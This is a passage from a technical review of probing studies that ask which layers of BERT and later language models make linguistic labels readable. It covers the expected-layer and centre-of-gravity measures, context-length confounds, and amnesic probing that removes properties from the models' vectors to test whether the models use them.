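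Tenney, Das and Pavlick rejected the simpler method of probing each layer on its own and choosing the best one, because information about a span may be spread over several layers and upper layers may discard what lower ones contained. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) show how much upper layers can discard. They probed 25 models one layer at a time for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy fell with depth in every group of English models, and in Turkish it dropped from about 0.95 to 0.25. A cumulative probe would hardly register this loss because it keeps its access to the early layers. Its scores can show at which layer a label first becomes readable, but not whether the label remains readable in higher layers.

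A cumulative probe's score sometimes falls when a layer is added, especially over BERT's last one or two layers, even though the probe can in principle learn to give the new layer almost no weight. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute this to overfitting, and de Vries and colleagues explain similar drops in their Dutch results the same way. These drops distort the expected layer because they occur at the highest-numbered layers. If the toy model had a fourth layer that lowered the score from 88 to 87, the expected layer would fall from 1.56 to 24 / 17 ≈ 1.41, even though the scores for the first three layers had not changed.

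### Why the two measures can disagree

In the toy model, layer 3 improves the score by only 2 points but has the largest weight. This could happen if layer 3 repeats, in a clearer form, what layers 1 and 2 already contain. Cumulative scoring attributes most of the improvement to the earlier layers because they made the labels readable first. The full probe reads every layer at once, so it gives the most weight to the clearest layer, regardless of its position.

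The centre of gravity is computed from weights learned by minimising the probe's log loss on the training set, while the expected layer is computed from improvements in F1 on an evaluation set. A layer that makes the probe more certain of labels it already predicts correctly can therefore get a high weight without raising F1. The centre of gravity also includes layer 0, while the expected layer starts at layer 1.

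Easy examples add to the difference. If most labels can be predicted from a nearby word alone, the early layers will produce most of the improvement, but the probe may still put a lot of weight on later layers for the remaining hard cases.

### The results for BERT-large

Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied both measures to the 24-layer BERT on the eight edge probing tasks. For comparison, equal improvements from all 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, and equal weights on all 25 sets of vectors would give a centre of gravity of 12.

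| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |

Parts of speech have the lowest expected layer, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Language-processing software traditionally ran these steps in a similar order, each using the output of the one before, which is why the paper's title refers to a "classical NLP pipeline". The centres of gravity give broadly the same order, but four of the tasks fall within 0.7 of a layer of each other, and dependencies come slightly after semantic roles. Given how much learned weights can vary, only parts of speech at the bottom and coreference at the top look distinct.

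The embeddings alone are enough to predict 89% of part-of-speech tags, so the expected layer of 3.4 describes only the minority of tags that context helps to correct.

For many tasks, most of the improvement comes in layers 1 to 7, while the weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point out that the largest single improvement comes within the first four layers for every task, and in layer 1 for six of the eight. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early improvements to shallow cues that let a probe guess many labels, while harder examples are resolved much later. They also observe that the highest weights tend to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improve the score. This fits the idea that the full probe gives more weight to layers where the relevant information is complete.

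Niu and colleagues also measured how well each summary correlates with the pipeline order, ranking the tasks as in the table. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity. Much of the difference comes from proto-roles and relations, which rank last but have centres of gravity close to the 12 that equal weights would give. Without these two tasks, the correlation for the centre of gravity rises above 0.85, though this figure is rough because only six tasks remain.

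#### Entities

Entity labels have a lower expected layer than dependency labels, although the paper's abstract places entities after parsing. The labels of many names become readable in layer 1, and smaller improvements continue through much of the network. Tenney, Das and Pavlick infer that many names can be labeled from limited context. They suggest that the later improvements may involve finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organization or to a place with a government.

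Some of the improvement in layer 1 may come from combining the tokens inside a name rather than from outside context. Likewise, the low expected layer for constituents may partly reflect how early BERT combines the words of a phrase.

#### Relations and proto-roles

On relations and proto-roles, the scores improve gradually across nearly all the layers, and the learned weights are almost even. An expected layer of 9 or 10 is therefore the average of a wide spread and does not identify a place where BERT works out these labels. For coreference, which has an expected layer of 9.5, the weights do lean towards the upper layers.

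Tenney, Das and Pavlick find that syntactic information is generally easier to localise than semantic information. They leave open whether BERT has trouble representing the right abstractions for relations and proto-roles, or whether such information is inherently harder to localise. A third possibility is that training ended before the layer weights moved far from their starting values, which are normally equal. These two tasks have far fewer training examples than most of the others, so nearly equal weights may reflect the probe's limited training more than where BERT encodes the information.

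### Other models

Tenney, Das and Pavlick call their study exploratory and say further work is needed to establish whether its trends hold beyond BERT. The 12-layer BERT showed the same general order as the larger model, with each task at about the same relative depth. This suggests that the order does not depend on a particular number of layers, but the two models share their design and training data.

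De Vries and colleagues repeated both measurements on a Dutch BERT and on multilingual BERT, using Dutch data for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference. They found roughly the same order in both. The weights peaked earlier in the multilingual model, however, so the depth at which a task peaks is not a fixed property of the 12-layer design. They also note that a centre of gravity matches the peak only if the weights have a roughly normal distribution. (The order itself is open to challenge, since Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results but showed that rankings change with context length.)

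*Derivational Probing* (2025) used the expected layer to compare parts of a single grammatical tree. Its probe predicts which words are linked, and the score is the share of links it gets right. In both sizes of BERT, on simple Wikipedia sentences such as "The film received positive reviews from critics", the links inside phrases like "positive reviews" had lower expected layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In GPT-2, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers, so building up from phrases to the whole sentence may not be typical of left-to-right models.

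*Derivational Probing* also tested whether the layer at which links appear matters for choosing the right verb form, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When the models preferred the wrong form, the links around the main verb tended to appear too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. The paper infers that these links have an optimal range of layers in which to appear. But BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 examples and BERT-large on 17, too few to support much of a conclusion.

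Some labels are readable from the start rather than becoming readable at a later layer. Li and Subramani could predict inflectional features, such as plural or past tense, at every depth of the models they tested, from BERT to Llama-3.1 8B. In English, a linear probe was right for about 90% of words or more throughout. Such features are often visible in the word itself, so a probe can already read them from the embedding, and the expected layer would describe only the small gain in accuracy after that.

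### Following one sentence through the layers

Individual sentences may not follow the order found by averaging over thousands of examples. To look for such cases, Tenney, Das and Pavlick ran the cumulative probes for the five tasks that use the OntoNotes corpus on the same sentences from its development set. At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct label with that of the most probable incorrect one. Since most labels are easy to predict from the start, they used a heuristic to find ambiguous sentences.

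In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" means the sports team, but the entity probe on the embeddings labels it as a place. In their poster, Tenney, Das and Pavlick report that in the 12-layer BERT the entity label shifts from place to organization over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role probe has already settled by layer 2 or 3 on labeling "toronto" as the thing that gets smoked (A1).

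The second sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical", where "China Today" is a television network. The probes first treat "today" as a common noun, a date and an indication of when something happened. The changes then come in this order:

| Task | First reading | Later reading | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | common noun | proper noun | 3–5 |
| Entity | date | organization | 4–5 |
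| Semantic role | time of the event | the one who acts (A0) | 6–9 |

Here the order matches the pipeline, but in the "toronto" sentence the semantic role becomes clear before the entity type. Tenney, Das and Pavlick conclude that the pipeline order holds on average but that BERT often departs from it in individual sentences. Their selected examples show that such departures happen but don't measure how often they do.

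A trace like this gives unusually direct evidence that a span's vectors contain information from its context. The probe predicts a place from the embedding of "toronto" alone but an organization by layer 7, so by then the vectors must contain information from other words that favours the team.

The entity result for "china today" is weaker evidence than the part-of-speech result, because the span has two words. BERT may recognise the name by combining them, without using the rest of the sentence. The part-of-speech probe's span is "today" alone, so the change to a proper noun requires information from at least one other word. That information may come from the neighbouring word "china" rather than from farther away.

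The layer at which a prediction changes is less certain than the change itself. A different probe makes the prediction at each depth, with its own training and layer weights, so a small shift in a close decision may come from differences between the probes rather than from BERT. A shift that continues over several layers, as with "toronto", is more convincing. Running the same probes on a sentence like "he visited toronto in the summer" would be a useful check. If they predicted a place at every depth, that would show that the words around "toronto" caused the change in the original sentence.

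The order of the decisions also does not show that one caused another. Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe the entity label as revised after BERT has determined the semantic role, and they write in their abstract that higher-level information disambiguates lower-level decisions. But the semantic role probe receives the vectors for both "smoked" and "toronto", while the entity probe receives only those for "toronto". The role prediction may settle earlier because its probe has more input, and BERT may never use the role to classify "toronto". Tenney, Das and Pavlick caution that finding a pattern with a probe does not reveal how the model uses it, and that failing to find one does not prove its absence. They recommend combining probes with studies of the model's behaviour.

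## Why the order of tasks across layers depends on distance and metric

Parts of speech become readable early in BERT and coreference much later, as measured by expected layer. This order may partly reflect how far apart each task's spans are, and the depth assigned to a task also depends on how researchers calculate it. Tenney and colleagues took the order as a sign that BERT retraces the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline, which assumes that the kind of label determines the depth.

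### Context length

Slobodkin and colleagues repeated the expected-layer measurement on the 12-layer BERT for every edge probing task except parts of speech. They reproduced the earlier findings but disputed what they mean. They suspected that the depth of a label depends partly on its context length, which they define as the smallest number of tokens that BERT has to process to predict it. In practice, they measure from the start of the first span to the end of the last one:

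two spans [i₁, j₁) and [i₂, j₂): context length = j₂ − i₁

one span [i₁, j₁): context length = j₁ − i₁

In "I eat strawberry ice cream", the edge between "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" has a context length of 4, and the edge between "eat" and "I" has a context length of 2.

One experiment tested whether length matters by keeping only the test examples up to a certain length and raising the limit one token at a time. As longer examples were included, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, all of which use two spans.

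Attention can reach any token in a single layer, so distance alone does not require BERT to use more layers. Long examples may have harder labels, such as subordinate clauses instead of articles. The probes may also handle long examples less well. Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on the whole dataset and separated the examples by length only for testing, so a probe could have been trained on few examples of the rarer lengths.

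For tasks with one span, such as entity and constituent labeling, context length is just the length of the span, so it does not measure how far away the useful outside words are. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" has a context length of 1, although "playoffs", three words later, helps to identify it as a team.

### How an average can reverse the order

Slobodkin and colleagues then grouped the examples by length into ranges three tokens wide, such as 3–5, with a final range for the longest examples. In every range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But if a dataset contained only dependencies of length 9 or more and only entities of length 3–5, dependencies would have the higher expected layer.

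A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expected layers of two tasks are as follows:

| Task | Short examples | Long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 90% | 5.7 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

Task A becomes readable one layer before task B for both short and long examples. But on average it becomes readable 1.4 layers after task B, because most of task A's examples are long, and long examples become readable at later layers. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

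The toy averages count every example equally, but the real expected layer gives more weight to groups of examples with larger improvements. Suppose the probe for task B improves by 20 points on long examples and by 5 on short ones. If the score is plain accuracy, the long examples contribute 0.1 × 20 = 2 points to the overall improvement and the short ones 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The expected layer is then

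(2 × 7 + 4.5 × 4) / 6.5 ≈ 4.9

instead of 4.3. A small number of long examples can therefore raise the expected layer more than their share of the data would suggest.

Slobodkin and colleagues found a similar case with semantic roles and constituents. Semantic roles had a higher expected layer than constituents in every length range, but the order would reverse if all the semantic roles had a length of 0–2 and all the constituents had a length of 9 or more.

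Both reversals depend on extreme mixtures of lengths. The result for dependencies is still relevant to the original study, where entities came out lower than dependencies, contrary to the paper's abstract. When the lengths are equal, the order in the 12-layer BERT matches the abstract.

### Comparing tasks at the same length

To compare tasks on real mixtures of lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues treated context length as a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. The choice of task affects the lengths of the examples, and the lengths affect the expected layer. The natural direct effect is the difference between two tasks that remains when both have the same distribution of lengths:

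NDE(t₁ → t₂) = Σ_c [E(ℓ | c, t₂) − E(ℓ | c, t₁)] × P(c | t₁)

Here c is a range of lengths, E(ℓ | c, t) is the expected layer of task t in that range, and P(c | t₁) is the share of task t₁'s examples that fall in it. In the toy example, task B is one layer later than task A in both ranges, so the natural direct effect from A to B is 1 whichever task's lengths are used. The ordinary difference, B minus A, is 4.3 − 5.7 = −1.4.

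Each pair of tasks has two values for this effect, one calculated with each task's own lengths. One difference between tasks grew by 1.24 layers, a sizeable amount in a 12-layer model. This was a more than fiftyfold increase, mostly because the difference started at less than 0.03 layers. Another difference shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%, and some pairs of tasks switched order.

The researchers also calculated how far each task's expected layer could move as the mixture of lengths changes. Under their method, any mixture gives an average between the task's lowest and highest values across the length ranges. If these intervals overlap for two tasks, as they do for proto-roles and relations, either task can come first. Across all seven tasks, the intervals allow 196 rankings. One is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference and proto-roles, in that order.

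However, seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so the intervals rule out 96% of the rankings. The remaining 196 are all possible only if the lengths can be chosen freely for each task. A ranking that ignores length is still unreliable for tasks whose expected layers are close. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths, which avoids choosing a mixture of lengths.

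### Other differences between examples

Tasks matched on length may still not be comparable. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well structural probes recover each of 42 grammatical relations from five models, ranging from BERT-base to GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters. A structural probe learns a linear map that places words close together if few links separate them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Joining the closest words then gives a predicted tree.

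In all five models, the share of links that the probe recovered fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. For some relations, such as negation and auxiliary verbs, this share was almost exactly linear in the logarithm of distance. Other relations, including clauses that serve as complements ("I think he needs cookies"), departed widely from that pattern.

Vigneaux and colleagues also found that more diverse head words, as measured by their embeddings, made a relation harder to recover. Together with the average and spread of the distances, this diversity predicted most of the variation in recovery between relations. A relation's frequency was a poor predictor. Links between loosely joined clauses, as in "I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer", were about as common as links to an expletive such as "there", but the probe recovered far fewer of them.

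These results concern how well a probe recovers relations, not the layer at which the relations become readable. But if diverse heads also make a label readable only at a later layer, the labels for two tasks with the same context lengths could become readable at different layers for reasons unrelated to whether the tasks are syntactic or semantic.

Distance may also contribute to the finding in *Derivational Probing* that, in BERT, links inside phrases have lower expected layers than links around the main verb. In one of its examples, "The film received positive reviews from critics", the links inside phrases join neighbouring words: "the" and "film", "positive" and "reviews", "from" and "critics". The verb's links to "film", "reviews" and "from" cover one, two and three words. BERT may combine small phrases before the whole clause, but a preference for short links would produce a similar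 result.

### Does the order pass a statistical test?

Niu and colleagues tested whether the published numbers support the pipeline, without changing the lengths. The expected layer correlates strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93, p = 0.0005), but the centre of gravity correlates weakly, and that correlation is not statistically significant (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). A p-value of 0.44 means that a correlation at least this strong would occur 44% of the time if the centre of gravity and the pipeline order were unrelated, so the result is no evidence of a relationship. It is also only weak evidence against one, because with eight tasks a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

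Even the strong correlation between expected layer and pipeline order may have less to do with depth than it seems. Niu and colleagues also measured how unevenly each task's improvements are distributed over the layers, and this unevenness correlates with pipeline order almost as strongly (r = −0.87, p = 0.005). The improvements for tasks late in the pipeline are spread more evenly across the network.

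Spreading a task's gains evenly over more layers is enough to raise its expected layer. If one task gains equally from each of layers 1 to 4 and another from each of all 24 layers, their expected layers are 2.5 and 12.5. Niu and colleagues argue that the results fit a different account equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information runs in parallel through all the layers and semantic information is spread more evenly.

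They also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers are ordinal and give the order of the layers but not the distances between them. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may change the vectors much more than the step from layer 20 to layer 21. If performance on a task improves only at layers 1 and 19, by equal amounts, the task's expected layer is 10, even though performance did not improve there.

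As an alternative that uses only ranks, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by how much each improved the score and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the layers' order in the network. Kendall's τ is the share of layer pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means that every layer improves the score less than the layer before it.

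| Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.66 |
| Constituents | 0.41 |
| Dependencies | 0.49 |
| Entities | 0.38 |
| Semantic roles | 0.33 |
| Coreference | 0.43 |
| Proto-roles | 0.37 |
| Relations | 0.26 |

All the values are positive, so early layers tend to improve results more than later layers on every task. The values tend to be lower for tasks later in the pipeline (r = −0.79, p = 0.02). The tendency that Tenney and colleagues described therefore persists without averaging layer numbers, but as a gradual shift away from the early layers.

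The objection to averages is also somewhat overstated. A layer number counts steps of processing, so an average number of steps is meaningful even if the steps do different amounts of work. Niu and colleagues' own correlations with the pipeline order treat its eight tasks as evenly spaced, which is no easier to justify. Their point about spread is stronger, because a single average cannot distinguish a task that becomes readable in the middle of the network from one that improves a little at every layer.

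### GridLoc

Scalar mixing has another limitation, which is that it learns one set of layer weights for all sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that chooses new weights for every sentence, over tokens as well as layers. It computes two weighted sums:

v⁽ˡ⁾ = Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

v = Σₗ βₗ v⁽ˡ⁾

The probe takes a weighted sum of the token vectors in each layer l, then combines these sums across layers into one vector v. A small recurrent network computes the token weights α from the sentence's vectors, and the layer weights β depend on the per-layer sums. A classifier then predicts the label from v.

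A test of GridLoc on the 12-layer BERT used the ten whole-sentence tasks of Conneau and colleagues, with 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training for each. These tasks are usually grouped as surface (such as sentence length), syntactic and semantic. The layer with the highest weight correlated moderately with this grouping, at τ = 0.50. Without the two surface tasks, the correlation fell to 0.13. For published scores from probes on individual layers, it fell from 0.60 to 0.27. The layers separated surface tasks from the others, but did not separate syntactic tasks from semantic ones.

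The grouping may partly explain this result. It classes tense and subject number as semantic, though one of the paper's reviewers objected that both are arguably grammatical. The result is therefore weak evidence about clearer cases, such as how dependencies compare with coreference.

The layer weights were also unstable. When the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the highest-weighted layer varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.2 layers under one seed and 0.8 under another. In a run on a different task, the average weights did not settle until about the fifteenth round of training. If a researcher trained each probe only once, this variation could easily produce a difference of a layer or two between tasks.

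Token positions were much more consistent. For most sentences, GridLoc gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. For tense, the most weight went to the verb or its ending, and for the subject's number, it went to the subject noun. This is expected when the word itself reveals the answer, so it is not evidence that context has reached those vectors.

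The exception was a task on the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, where the probe favoured different parts of speech at different layers. On average, it gave prepositions their highest weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. A strict pipeline would handle all parts of speech at one stage, so this spread is evidence against one. De Vries and colleagues likewise concluded from an analysis of part-of-speech tagging that the pipeline is not neatly ordered.

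### Gains from one layer to the next

The layer where a probe predicts a label most accurately may add very little to what earlier layers provide. Suppose a probe on the embeddings labels 80% of words correctly, and probes on layers 1, 2 and 3 label 88%, 91% and 92% correctly. Layer 3 has the highest accuracy, but it adds only 1 of the 12 points gained over the embeddings, while layer 1 adds 8.

Kunz and Kuhlmann measured these local gains by adapting conditional probing, with the previous layer as the baseline instead of the embedding:

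gain(l) = accuracy([h⁽ˡ⁾ ; h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾]) − accuracy(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

They then expressed each layer's gain as a share of the total, counting losses as zero:

share(l) = max(0, gain(l)) / Σₖ max(0, gain(k))

Cumulative scoring also measures what each layer adds, but its probe receives a mixture of all the layers below. Here the probe receives the vectors of only two neighbouring layers, concatenated to avoid blending them.

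Kunz and Kuhlmann applied the measure to seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a single language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish or Turkish. They used probes with 64 hidden units and averaged the probes' accuracy over ten random seeds.

One pair of tasks separated words used as their most frequent part of speech from words that were not. In the other pair, the probe read a single word's vector and predicted the position of either its parent (the word it depends on) or its grandparent (the parent's parent). In "The lawyer questioned the judge", the parent of the first "the" is "lawyer", one word to the right, and its grandparent is "questioned", two words to the right.

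The table gives the average share of the total gain that came from the first few layers. If all 12 layers contributed equally, the figures would be 8%, 17% and 25%.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layers 1–2 | Layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 24% | 54% | 76% |
| Less frequent tag | 35% | 62% | 77% |
| Parent | 20% | 47% | 67% |
| Grandparent | 16% | 40% | 61% |

On every task, most of the gain comes from the first three layers. On less frequent tags, for example, single-layer accuracy peaks at layer 6.1 on average, but the largest local gain comes at layer 1.3. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most useful features for these tasks are surprisingly shallow. They add that in a human-made pipeline, a part-of-speech tagger belongs at the step where it adds the tags, even if later steps keep using them. By that standard, all four tasks belong in BERT's early layers.

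The choice of measure also affects the order. Kunz and Kuhlmann expected less frequent tags to emerge later than the usual ones because they should depend more on context. The less frequent tags did peak later in single-layer accuracy, but they emerged earlier when measured by local gains. As expected, a larger share of the gain came from later layers for grandparents than for parents, but the largest local gains for the two tasks came at almost the same layer (2.0 and 2.1). Grandparents are also often farther away than parents, so distance could explain some of the difference in shares.

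The first three layers supplied 79% of the gain on parents in the Czech model but only 27% in the Hebrew model. In the Hebrew model, they supplied 51% of the gain on grandparents, which reverses the expected order. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause of the difference between them is unclear.

Some of the variation may come from the measure itself. It counts random rises in accuracy as gains but random falls as zero, so they don't cancel out. This matters most when the total gain is small, as it is for most frequent tags, where the embeddings already do well. Noise in the nine later layers would tend to inflate their share, so the first three could dominate even more than the measure shows. Kunz and Kuhlmann also point out that information can bypass a layer and become readable again afterwards, and the measure would then count it as new.

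### Layer order in later models

Evidence from larger left-to-right models is mixed. In *Echoes of BERT*, a 2025 version of their study, Li and Subramani tested eight tasks and reported much the same order in BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. They associated parts of speech and dependencies with early layers, entities and semantic roles with middle layers, and coreference and relations with later ones. The version published in July 2026 focuses on two properties of individual words, their base form and their inflection, and its abstract does not mention the eight-task order. The 2025 result is encouraging for the pipeline account, but addressing Slobodkin and colleagues' argument would require a control for context length.

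Of the two properties that Li and Subramani kept, inflection stays readable at every depth while the base form fades, so the two do not form a sequence. A linear probe's accuracy on the base form fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a successor to BERT, but stayed fairly high in Pythia-6.9B, a left-to-right model. The decline was less severe with a small nonlinear probe, so some of the information that appears to be lost in the upper layers is still there, in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

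Parts of speech can also be about equally readable at different depths of a large model. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) predicted them from the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's vector as a small number of active features. At three successive depths, the macro-averaged F1 was 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81, while accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. A nearly flat curve is compatible with a low expected layer, but it is no reason to assign parts of speech to the early layers alone.

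According to *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), He and colleagues found in 2024 that grammatical features were distributed throughout GPT-2's layers and varied with sentence complexity. This fits the finding in *Derivational Probing* that links inside phrases and links around the main verb had similar expected layers in GPT-2. The 2024 result also suggests that sentence complexity, like context length, can change the apparent depth of a task.

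*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) gives more support to a division of linguistic tasks by depth. It reports linguistic patterns across the layers of BERT, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, based on structures in their vectors that it calls magnets. In BERT, magnets in early layers influenced a syntactic task more than a semantic or pragmatic one, and the pattern was reversed for magnets in late layers. The paper did not run this test on the larger models, and one task of each kind is limited evidence for claims about syntax and semantics in general.

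The attention mask also complicates comparisons between BERT and left-to-right models. In a left-to-right model, the expected layer covers only the examples that a probe can get right from the spans and the context to their left. The two kinds of model could therefore have different expected layers even if they processed language in the same order.

### What survives of the 2019 claim

Both Slobodkin and colleagues and de Vries and colleagues repeated the measurements and got similar results. Niu and colleagues' rank-based test also supports a general trend in which part-of-speech tagging depends most on the early layers and tasks later in the pipeline use more of the network.

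The evidence does not support assigning each task to its own layers in BERT. The early layers produce the largest improvements for almost every task, and tasks that are close together in the order, such as dependencies and entities, can swap positions when the mix of context lengths changes. For large left-to-right models, even the general trend will remain uncertain until someone compares the tasks at matched context lengths and over several random seeds.

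## From readable information to information the model uses

A high edge probing score is direct evidence only that a label is readable from a span's vectors. It does not directly show that a certain layer moved context into the span, or that the model relies on that information in its own predictions.

In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes can classify "toronto" as an organization from BERT's vectors for that word by layer 7. The information from "playoffs" may have reached those vectors before layer 7. An earlier layer could have copied it in a form the probes could not use, and later layers could have converted it into something like "team" without drawing on any other token. BERT may also never use the result. To predict a masked word later in the text, it could attend to "playoffs" directly, without using the information in the vector for "toronto".

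The same example shows why a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. A probe on the earlier layer would still have predicted "place", although that layer already contained the decisive evidence. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) created a similar situation in the 12-layer BERT by removing from one layer everything that let a linear probe predict parts of speech. When they did this at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The remaining information, such as the identity of the words, was enough for BERT to recover the parts of speech.

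A property can also be readable when the model has no need for it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task. A probe on the sentence vectors still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For models trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Most of the tense information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. In a related comparison, starting from random embeddings instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

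### Removing a property and watching the predictions

Amnesic probing tests reliance by erasing a property from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model predicts words. Elazar and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the frozen vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
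4. Pass the changed vectors on to the model's own word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with the original.

For a classifier with a single weight vector θ, the removal is

h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

If h is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 1), then θ · h is 4 and ‖θ‖² is 2, so h′ is (1, −1). The classifier's score, θ · h′, is then 0, as it would be for any other vector projected in the same way.

Any damage to the vectors might hurt word prediction, so the method has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct labels back as extra input and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy then recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the earlier drop in accuracy.

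The table shows results for BERT's final layer. The input words were visible, so BERT predicted 94% of them correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
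| Entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are clearly readable, but removing them does not hurt BERT's performance. The model may use them in earlier layers but not at the top.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was below 0.1 (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probing score does not mean the model uses the information. The phrase-boundary result supports this well, but the correlation is weak evidence. Entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because 86% of the words share one label. Ranking the properties by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label raises the correlation with importance to 0.77. Six properties are too few to make either correlation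 reliable.

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions of function words most. With the words masked, its accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one case, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

The layers where removing a property does the most damage also differ from the layers where that property first becomes readable. When the input words were visible, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, a loss of 41 points, although part of speech has the lowest expected layer in edge probing. These results are compatible because BERT can keep using a property many layers after it becomes readable. Removal at layer 11 also leaves BERT almost no layers in which to rebuild the lost information.

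#### A gentler removal

The size of these effects depends heavily on the removal method. For dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with two methods that remove only about one direction per label. Mean projection takes the difference between the average vector of the words with a label and the average of all other words. LEACE takes more computation but provably removes all linearly readable information about the property.

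Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal. The starting accuracy was 94.1.

| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this rerun, the original method fails its own control on two of the three properties because random removal does more harm than targeted removal. The gentler methods pass the control on all three, and their results suggest that removing dependency-label information lowers BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 points, far less than the 87 points in the original study.

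Even so, the random control is too weak for the gentler methods. In the tests with masked words, removing dependency labels by mean projection left the vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the originals, while removing the same number of random directions left a similarity of 0.97. Because random removal changes the vectors less, it would probably harm BERT's predictions less even if BERT didn't use dependencies. A better control would change the vectors as much as removing the labels does. Both studies also remove only information that a linear probe can read, and they may remove other information that correlates with the label.

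### Number on its way from noun to verb

In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT can choose "goes" over "go" at a masked verb only if it uses the number of "boy". Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tracked this number information through BERT's 12 layers. Every masked word starts with the same embedding, so a probe at the masked verb can't detect the number at first. By about layer 7, a linear probe can read it there almost perfectly.

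They then used Elazar and colleagues' original method to remove grammatical number from the vectors at one position and one layer at a time. Removing it at the noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb form up to layer 8, while removing it at the masked verb did harm only after layer 9. So for several layers, number was readable at the verb but BERT did not depend on it there, presumably because it could still get the number from elsewhere in the sentence.

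A probe may also read a different encoding from the one BERT uses. A probe trained on both nouns and verbs read grammatical number almost perfectly from each, yet removing its directions at the masked verb had little effect. Removing the directions of a probe trained on masked verbs had an effect at the masked verb but not at the noun. BERT evidently uses different directions for the two kinds of word. These cross-tests also serve as a control, because they show that removing directions does not always do damage.

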